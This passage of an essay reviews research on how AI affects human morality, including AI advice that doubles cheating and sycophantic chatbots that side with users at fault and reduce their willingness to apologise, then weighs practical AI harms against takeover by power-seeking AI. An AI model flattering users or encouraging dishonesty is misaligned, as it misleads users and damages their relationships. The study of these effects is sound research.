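If everyone had told the truth, the average report would have been about 3.5. People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some of them were already lying. Advice to cheat raised the average to 4.59 when AI had written it and 4.58 when a person had. Measured from 3.5, the advice more than doubled the amount of lying, whichever source it came from. Telling people that the advice came from AI, a popular proposal for regulating chatbots, didn't reduce the lying. Readers who weren't told the source guessed it correctly half the time, no better than chance.

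Advice to be honest had no effect, possibly because people tempted to cheat are looking for an excuse. The average report was 4.00 when the advice came from AI and 3.92 when it came from a person, both very close to the average with no advice. People who read advice to be dishonest rated lying as more justifiable than those who read advice to be honest (41 against 28 out of 100), and also thought it was more common.

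So bad advice from AI seems to corrupt people about as much as the same advice from a person. AI's effect on society would then depend on how often it gives such advice, compared with the friends and colleagues people would otherwise ask. The experiment couldn't measure that, because GPT-J recommended cheating only after the researchers had trained it to. Companies train today's chatbots not to recommend cheating, but these chatbots are also far more persuasive than GPT-J.

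### Flattery after a quarrel

Chatbots can be bad moral advisers without recommending anything dishonest, by telling users that they are in the right. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

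The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. Those who read the flattering reply were 28 per cent less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21 per cent less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot, and flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 10 per cent. When participants wrote letters to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

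This is closer to everyday morality than a die roll, because most people settle their disputes by apologising, explaining or giving way, without going to court. But Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, and had no neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been in the right, in which case apologising wasn't necessarily better.

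Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to see that person's point of view, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as willingness to apologise, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that flattery may do less damage than the comparison with a critical chatbot implies.

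The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants either talked to a flattering, neutral or critical chatbot 12 times about personal matters, or used no chatbot. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Flattery had no measurable effect on their intellectual humility (their willingness to accept that they might be wrong).

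People have always been able to find someone to take their side. Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering reply affected participants' judgement about as much when they were told it came from a person as when they were told it came from AI. The study compared the models' answers with human answers largely from strangers on Reddit and professional advice columnists, and a loyal friend who hears only one side of a quarrel might be nearly as flattering as a chatbot. But friends get tired of the subject, and some know the other person, while a chatbot is always available and hears only one side.

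Market pressure probably won't fix this. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it made them feel understood. Warning labels may not help either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a warning changes what people think of a flattering chatbot but not how much it sways them.

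People can rely on AI for moral judgements without noticing. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. Its answers still influenced people who knew a chatbot had written them, and those people underestimated the influence.

### Partners and role models

There is less evidence about the other two roles. Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan use "partner" to mean an accomplice, and neither the die-roll task nor the tax game let people and machines collude. Researchers know more about how people treat a machine on the other side of a transaction. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 paper by Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, cites a finding by Alain Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with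 a machine as when they deal with a person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. A shop that replaces its returns desk with a chatbot might therefore get more false claims, even if the chatbot doesn't encourage anyone to lie.

Knowing that a machine is involved can also make people treat each other worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that players in two-person games were less fair and less trusting when they knew ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, even though a real person still stood to gain or lose. When players couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was deciding, they earned about as much as pairs who knew they were both human. Players handed over about 41 per cent of their decisions when they could do so secretly. These results suggest that people stop showing ordinary courtesy when they think nobody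 is there to appreciate it, though they don't point to a collapse in cooperation.

As for role models, people who see others break a rule often break it too, but it is less clear whether they would copy a machine. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues found in 2018 that children aged seven to nine often went along with a group of robots that gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines, while adults didn't. The study tested conformity rather than morality, but it is some reason to pay more attention to children.

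### When AI makes people behave better

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, each group member decided how much to pay into a common fund, and everyone risked losing their remaining money if the fund fell short of a target. Groups that delegated these decisions to artificial agents cooperated more and reached the target more often. When an agent's instructions are set in advance, people can't change them midway out of fear or to take revenge on someone who paid too little.

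This result and the die-roll result may have the same explanation. People who delegate are further removed from the act, so they feel less discomfort about lying but also less anger and temptation. Which effect matters more probably depends on the situation. Delegation could do harm where guilt is the main thing that stops people from behaving badly, as with expense claims, and could help where they behave badly mostly out of impatience or spite.

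AI can also mediate disagreements. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that used a small group's opinions on a divisive political question to draft a statement they might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so this doesn't show that AI is better than a trained mediator, though most disputes never get one.

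Chatbots can disagree with people and still persuade them. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. In the experiments on quarrels, too, people who got the critical reply admitted fault more often. A chatbot could therefore be a useful moral adviser, but a company that made one would have to accept that many users would prefer a more flattering competitor.

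AI delegates may cause problems even if they behave well. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with one another on their behalf. At first the agents increase cooperation, but this can also make cooperative people less common over time, and eventually fewer people want a moral agent. This can happen in the model without anyone becoming less moral by using AI, because the mix of people in the population changes. The mechanism is possible, but so far there is no evidence that it operates anywhere.

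### The habit of judging for oneself

The philosopher Nir Eisikovits thinks the deepest loss from AI could happen without anyone cheating. In a 2023 essay, "AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think", he argued that as people hand more decisions to algorithms, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, they get less practice at making judgements and gradually become worse at it. By "existential" he means that AI threatens abilities people regard as essential to being human, not that he expects it to end the world.

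In the usual terms of the debate, losing moral judgement is a practical harm unless the skill becomes impossible to relearn. People relearn old skills when somebody still has them or has written them down. But moral judgement may be harder to recover than most skills, because people who had lost it might not realise it.

To support his claim, Eisikovits needs evidence that compares people's unaided performance before and after they came to rely on AI. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues made that comparison for experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before AI arrived, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the same time may explain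 the drop.

A moral version would have to follow people for years. Researchers might randomly give some new managers an AI adviser for decisions about staff, then take it away and see how well each group handled unfamiliar cases. To show a decline, the managers who had used AI would have to miss more relevant facts, such as one about an employee's illness, or be less able to explain their decisions. Disagreeing with the other group wouldn't be enough, because the right answer to a moral question is more open to dispute than whether a growth is present, and the managers may have learned something from the AI.

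No existing study comes close to showing that people who rely on AI lose the ability to make moral judgements without it. Sycophancy research shows only that AI can influence a judgement. The three-week experiment's finding on humility is slightly reassuring, but three weeks is a short time in which to lose a skill that people spend decades acquiring. People have also been handing moral judgements to priests, lawyers and advice columnists for centuries, apparently without losing the ability altogether. Eisikovits could reply that people consult AI far more often, and about matters as small as a single email. His claim is plausible, but it rests more on an analogy with other skills than on evidence about moral judgement.

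### From the laboratory to a whole society

Participants in the *Nature* die-roll experiment could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, so the results may not apply to fraud or tax evasion. However, the small sum may matter less than it seems. Johannes Abeler and colleagues pooled 90 experiments of this type in 2019 and found that people lied surprisingly little, and that larger rewards barely changed this. Köbis and colleagues also cite studies in which people who cheated in the die-roll task were more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or deceive customers.

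Those studies show that the task can identify dishonest people, but not that something which increases cheating in the task, such as a dial, would increase fare-dodging by a similar amount. The experiments also left out most of what keeps people honest outside the laboratory. Nobody risked a fine, a job or a friendship, and cheating in the die-roll task took money only from a research budget. All the participants in the *Nature* experiments were in the United States, and they had little time to get used to the machine or to hear how their neighbours were using it.

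The American tax authority estimates that people misreport about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report separately, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. An AI agent willing to lie could therefore misreport little of a person's wages but much more of their cash income, where the taxpayer's conscience is often the only safeguard. If the laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, they should do so first in cases like this, including insurance claims, student essays and online reviews.

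If using AI makes each person slightly less honest, the effect might stay small or might spread as people see others getting away with dishonesty. One-off experiments can't show which will happen. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on how behaviour spreads through populations, predicts that dishonesty will increase as people use more artificial delegates. But it calls for more research on how delegation develops across a population, which existing experiments don't cover.

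A tax authority could test this better than a laboratory can. It could offer randomly chosen self-employed people in some towns an AI agent that takes a general instruction to keep their tax low, and offer those in other towns an agent that makes them confirm every figure. Audits would show whether the first group declared less income. If their neighbours, who had no AI agent, also began to declare less over the following years, that would be the first good evidence that AI was weakening a shared norm as well as the honesty of its users.

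## Criteria for weighing common harms against a rare catastrophe

Probability, size, reversibility, the quality of the evidence, who bears the harm and how much a given effort would reduce it all seem relevant to weighing common harms against a rare catastrophe, but they don't all favour the same view. A tax authority might one day measure how much dishonesty AI adds to a country, but the figure wouldn't show how much that dishonesty matters compared with a small chance of everyone dying. Some people also object to settling the matter by adding up deaths.

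### Probability and size

The usual starting point is expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by its harm. A 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected harm as 1,000 certain deaths. Since people disagree so much about the probability of an AI catastrophe, it is often more useful to calculate the break-even probability, at which the catastrophe's expected harm equals a known, continuing harm.

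Homicide kills roughly 450,000 people a year, towards the upper end of the official estimates, or 4.5 million over ten years if the rate doesn't change. With 8.2 billion people alive, the break-even probability of extinction within those ten years is:

4.5 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.055%

The average person's chance of being murdered over a decade is about 1 in 1,800. If the risk of extinction over the same period is higher, the average person is more likely to die in that catastrophe than to be murdered.

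The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.05 per cent a decade, almost equal to the break-even figure. Spread the same way, the median AI expert's 3 per cent is about seven times break-even. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is at least 180 times break-even. So on expected deaths alone, someone who ranks AI extinction well below all the world's murders has to think extinction less likely than the median superforecaster does.

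This calculation compares AI with human violence, nearly all of which happens without AI. A comparison with AI's practical harms would need the number of deaths attributable to AI, which nobody knows. If it were 5,000 a year, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 164,000. Counting deaths also leaves out most of AI's practical harms, such as stolen savings, fake nudes and lost jobs.

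Practical harms are clearly more probable than a loss of control, because they are already happening, but a loss of control would do more damage. The accumulative scenarios fall in between, since several of their harms have begun but nobody has estimated how likely they are to add up to a catastrophe.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Many philosophers think that a count of deaths leaves out the worst thing about extinction. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

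Parfit's comparison must rest on the future that the second war would prevent, because with today's population the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only 82 million more. He argues that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so survivors of the first war might rebuild and have nearly all of human history ahead of them. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others, who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret that the greatest achievements of these kinds never came.

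Someone who thinks an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody will disagree, because people who never exist lose nothing. On that view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills 82 million more people.

The disagreement greatly affects the break-even probability. Counting as many future people as are alive today would halve it, to about 0.027 per cent. Counting ten future generations of that size would lower it to 0.005 per cent. If every life that might be lived in the next billion years counts equally, hardly any continuing harm can outweigh even a remote chance of extinction.

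A social collapse of the kind the accumulative view describes would be like the first war in Parfit's example if people eventually recovered, even after centuries. It would be like the second, and carry the extra weight Parfit gives to extinction, only if something stopped the survivors from ever rebuilding.

Most people don't seem to consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that allowed recovery. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, although participants did want to prevent extinction. More of them thought extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps people asked about humans think first of the individuals who would die.

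Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent among Americans and 40 per cent among Chinese participants. Their median estimates of the actual risk from all causes were lower, at 5 and 15 per cent respectively. An extinction risk of about 0.4 per cent would match the expected deaths from murder over the rest of the century. The participants' much higher thresholds can be consistent with that figure, because the highest priority has to outrank every other problem as well as murder.

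But people don't seem to base their priorities on such calculations. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. When these participants were then asked the same about human extinction, they gave a median threshold of 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent among the other participants. Yet they were no more willing to move resources from healthcare or education to preventing extinction. A short course in expected value didn't change people's priorities either.

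### Reversibility

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open. A city that leaves a wood standing can still build on the land next year, but if it builds now, it can't get the old trees back. Option value can justify paying to delay an irreversible step, even one that looks worthwhile on present information, because people may learn more in the meantime.

Reversibility is the criterion that most clearly favours the loss-of-control view, since nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Practical harms can also be irreversible for their victims, such as a man who is murdered or a girl who may never get every copy of a fake picture taken down. But police, courts and legislatures survive and can work to prevent the next case. In an accumulative scenario, the damage is reversible at first and becomes less so as institutions weaken, which is a reason to act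 early.

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses. If AI would speed up a cure for a disease, people will die of that disease during any delay. The economist Charles Jones found in a 2024 paper that if AI lowers death rates, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. Still, society has a sound reason to prefer a delay, because it can end one it regrets but can't reverse an extinction, although this doesn't help the patients who die before a cure arrives.

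### Quality of evidence

The evidence is best for practical harms, and it comes from police complaints, payroll records and experiments. The case that AI could escape human control combines recent incidents with a long argument about systems that don't exist yet. The accumulative view has some evidence for individual links in its causal chain, but almost none for the chain as a whole.

People disagree about how much evidence of a threat governments need before they act. Thorstad argues that the unusual level of international concern about extinction from AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and that doubts about the likelihood of extinction make poverty, global health and climate change relatively better causes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse,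 while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a threat to everybody would be worse than any of these errors.

The two positions conflict less if the strength of evidence required depends on the action it is meant to justify. A doctor will order an electrocardiogram for almost anyone with chest pain, but needs much better evidence before operating on the patient's heart. Similarly, weak evidence can justify testing AI systems and investigating incidents, but moving a large part of a health budget to AI safety would require much stronger evidence.

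By the time there is good evidence of a harm, the harm may also have happened. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for acting in advance when the technology is advancing fast, discoveries may spread quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. The essay gives the example of biased decision-making software, which has done less damage than the research might have led people to fear, and credits researchers who exposed the problem early. If that is right, the fact that little harm occurred is poor evidence that a warning was mistaken.

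The essay recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. AI agents that can do most office work fall within this horizon. The essay raises the question, about its own method, of whether truly transformative AI does too. The further a scenario lies beyond the horizon, the less present evidence can support or count against it.

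### What the next dollar achieves

The larger expected harm isn't always the better one to spend money on. Suppose $1 billion spent on preventing violence would cut murders by 1 per cent for ten years, saving 45,000 lives. To match that in expected lives saved, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.00055 percentage points. That is one part in 1,800 of the risk if the risk is 1 per cent, but one part in 100 if it is 0.055 per cent.

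The first money spent on a problem often achieves the most, because it pays for the easiest improvements. The United States already spends well over $100 billion a year on police, so another billion may not change much. AI safety receives far less, so cheap improvements may remain. But a city can count its murders before and after a new programme, whereas nobody could observe a fall in the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. Some safety spending could raise the risk, for example if it produced techniques that mainly helped companies build more powerful systems sooner.

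This criterion therefore favours practical harms for anyone who wants to know that the money achieved its purpose, but it could favour either side for those willing to act on rough estimates. Measures against accumulative risk, such as stronger courts, safer hospital computers and better unemployment insurance, have the advantage of being useful even if no catastrophe would have happened.

### A case that ignores future generations

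Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures close to that to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Since such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, an American's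 chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 per cent, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and, they think, lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Lowering the risk by that much saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
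3. If the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes the cost-benefit test under these cautious assumptions, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction and less cautious values for the other figures, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

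The weak point is the claim that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is a judgement nobody can check.

The result is also less about AI than it may seem, because pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise. They argue that these measures are worth funding just to prevent another pandemic like Covid. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. On their cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it removed about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for the decade. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, the spending would have to remove about 15 per cent of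 it.

Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out. A government that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security or pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would throw it out. They argue that a policy based on what living people would pay for their own safety could last and would achieve almost as much.

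### How much to spend against AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks the same kind of question about AI alone. Jones begins with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. He claims only that people will pay a lot to avoid a modest risk of death, not that this was the right amount.

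His main example assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction, with the danger arriving once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3 per cent, and if future people count as much as one extra generation the size of today's, it is 29.5 per cent.

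Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks between 0 and 2 per cent. Recommended spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones says spending should be at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

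These percentages look too high by Jones's own figures. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60 per cent of one year's GDP, or 6 per cent a year over ten years. Yet in his main example, the country spends more than one and a half years' GDP to remove two thirds of that risk. His March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If it included all ten years' costs and kept his other assumptions, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

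That answer would be misleading too, because it depends on the assumption that spending a year's GDP, around $30 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. The first few billion dollars could remove far more risk per dollar. If $10 billion removed 1 per cent of the removable risk, it would save 16,500 American lives in expectation, worth $165 billion before discounting. So Jones's work supports spending more on AI safety if cheap ways to reduce the risk exist, but it doesn't establish that they do, and it is a poor guide to what share of GDP to spend.

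His model shows that a risk can carry a large expected harm and still not justify any spending. In his main example, a risk of 0.1 per cent isn't worth spending anything on, even without any correction. Yet a 0.1 per cent risk of human extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, nearly twice as many as murder causes in ten years.

### When tiny probabilities take over

When threats are ranked by expected harm, a tiny probability of a large enough loss can outweigh any ordinary harm. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Suppose someone claims that 10 million billion people could live in the future, and that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them. The project would save 10 million lives in expectation, so it would rank above preventing every murder for ten years. Anyone who wanted the money for a different project could outrank this one by claiming that even more lives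 were at stake.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying in the next day, and healthy people that age don't worry about it. A ten-year extinction risk of 1 in 1,800 would still count. But a company could avoid the rule by considering its risk one day at a time, since each day's share would be well below the limit.

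*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that fanaticism isn't a problem for the AI debate because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. This is right about the total risk but less convincing about individual projects, since the $1 billion safety programme that matches the violence programme would have only about a 1-in-180,000 chance of preventing extinction. Governments accept such odds for road safety because thousands of small improvements together save a predictable number of lives, whereas a programme against extinction would save everyone or, far more probably, make no difference.

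In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad raises a different objection to giving future generations enormous weight. Many people who give them this weight also think that humanity faces a high risk of extinction, and Thorstad argues that a high risk undermines the case for it. In a simple model with the same risk *r* every century, lowering this century's risk by an amount *d* adds *d* ÷ *r* centuries to humanity's expected future. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, lowering it once by 0.1 percentage points adds only half a year, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the same reduction adds a hundred years.

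This conclusion doesn't follow if the present is a "time of perils", with a high risk now and a very low one later. If the risk were 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the reduction would again add a hundred years. Someone who fears AI might find this plausible, since humanity may only have to get through the invention of superintelligence once. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good support, but accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable, just not astronomically so. His argument doesn't affect the cases that Shulman, Thornley and Jones base on the benefits to people already alive.

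All these calculations also depend on probabilities that somebody had to guess. The break-even method reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Nobody has to choose between 1 and 10 per cent, because both are above the break-even point of 0.055 per cent. But a critic who thinks the evidence supports no number at all won't agree that the true figure must be above that point, and the effect of safety spending is at least as hard to estimate as the risk.

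### Precaution without a reliable number

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, because precautions can cause serious harm too. AI research might lead to human extinction, and banning it might prevent a cure for cancer, so the principle would forbid both the research and the ban.

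For catastrophes, Sunstein recommends a more limited rule. Regulators should account for the expected harm even when the worst case is unlikely, then add a margin of safety, much as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back. When regulators can't assign probabilities, they may reasonably guard against the worst outcome, as long as doing so doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. This rule makes independent testing of powerful AI easier to justify than a permanent ban, whose costs could be very large.

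*Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests that a catastrophic risk should be taken seriously even when its probability is low. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed to keep catastrophic failures to no more than 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had too few past launches to settle the matter but still had to decide whether to fly. The paper proposes commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough standard for a technology that might kill everyone.

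A one-in-10-million chance of extinction equals 820 expected deaths. That is more than enough to justify an investigation, but small compared with 4.5 million murders. The threshold for paying attention to a risk is low, so a risk can meet it without deserving more money than murder prevention.

### Rights, fairness and accountability

A murder and a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each of a thousand people both count as one expected death, but many moral views treat them differently. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that people should compare individuals' complaints one at a time. He imagined a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. He thought rescuers should interrupt the broadcast, however many viewers would miss the game, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as the technician's.

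A schoolgirl whose classmates have made fake nudes of her has already suffered a serious harm, while everyone else may face a 1-in-1,800 chance of a worse one from a catastrophe. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to compare her harm with that small risk, which favours the practical view, or with the deaths that would follow if the catastrophe happened, which favours the loss-of-control view.

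Fairness also depends on who bears the harm. Practical harms often fall on people who gained little from AI, such as a graduate who can't get a first job. Extinction would affect everyone, though the companies taking the risk would have received most of the profits beforehand. In an accumulative decline, poorer people would probably suffer first. Taking money from people who are already worse off to prevent a speculative disaster would place the largest burden on them, even if the overall calculation favored it.

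Rights limit which harms can be justified by their expected benefits. A company that makes an app for faking nudes has to stop, and can't justify continuing by giving the profits to AI safety, even if the donation would save more lives in expectation than the app could ever harm. Governments and charities should weigh one harm against another when they have limited money and caused neither.

Rights can also support the loss-of-control view. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's head wrongs the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. Jacob Coxon's charge that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" can be read as a complaint that they are taking the risk without permission. Drivers also endanger strangers, but they follow common rules, the odds of harm are much lower, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

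Legal liability deters common harms better than it deters catastrophes. A court can punish a fraudster or make a company compensate its victims, which deters others. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that liability deters people poorly when the harm could exceed everything they own, because they can't lose more than that. No AI company could pay for a disaster that killed a billion people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Any accountability for such risks has to come beforehand, through inspections, licences or compulsory insurance. In an accumulative decline, the courts might survive for a long time, but they would struggle to determine which of thousands of companies and officials had caused it.

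The table below applies the criteria to sexual deepfakes, a takeover by power-seeking AI, and a permanent collapse after AI's practical harms have weakened institutions. "High" means the criterion gives strong reason to act on that harm now. The scores are judgements. Adding them up would be a mistake, because size and reversibility partly measure the same thing and people can reasonably weight the criteria differently.

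| Criterion | Sexual deepfakes | Takeover by power-seeking AI | Collapse through accumulated harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | High: already happening | Medium: forecasts range from far below 1% to above 10% | Medium: some of the harms have begun, but nobody has estimated the chance of collapse |
| Size | Low: at least 1.2 million child victims a year in 11 countries, but few deaths | High: could kill or disempower everyone | High: could kill billions |
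| Irreversibility | Low for society, though often high for victims | High: nobody could correct it | Medium: people can repair the damage until late on |
| Quality of evidence | High: surveys and confirmed reports | Low to medium: incidents support the early steps only | Low: evidence for some links, little for the chain |
| Who bears it | High: mostly girls and women, who gain nothing from it | Medium: everyone, including people with no say | Medium: poorer people first, then everyone |
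| Reduction for a given effort | High: known remedies with measurable results | Uncertain: early work may be cheap, but nobody can measure its effect | Medium: many remedies are useful anyway, but none is enough alone |
| Rights and fairness | High: a direct wrong to each victim | High: a deadly risk imposed without consent | Medium: many smaller wrongs by different people |
| Accountability | Medium: courts can act afterwards if they find the offender | High: checks must come beforehand | Medium: courts may survive but can't easily assign blame |

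## Which developments would shift the balance

Many of those judgements could change within a few years, for different kinds of reasons. A careful study of how much fraud AI adds would improve the evidence without changing the amount of fraud. If an electricity company lets an AI system run its grid, the stakes rise even though the system is as reliable as before, because an error that once spoiled a report can now black out a city. If the company then dismisses the engineers who can run the grid by hand, it loses the chance to correct a mistake.

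Losing that chance matters even before the evidence is clear, because evidence only helps people who can still act on it. If the company finds a dangerous flaw after two years, it can switch back the same day only if it kept its engineers. Someone who thinks a flaw is unlikely can still think that option is worth their pay, so people who disagree widely about the danger of AI could agree to keep them. A developer that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download also gives up an option, because it can never recall the copies.

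### What the disputants say would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The participants had eight weeks to read, argue and make forecasts, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried experts became less worried, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public having begun to pay attention after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics.

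Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of this gap. Part of it comes from the researchers' definition, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent tyranny over billions of people wouldn't qualify. When they asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group. Different expectations about the speed of change explain much of the rest. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

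The researchers mainly looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider catastrophe if it happened. To illustrate the value of a good crux, the report describes a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of a reassuring event at 20 per cent. If the event happens, the participant's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates must average 25 per cent, because someone who expects evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction should already have moved it.

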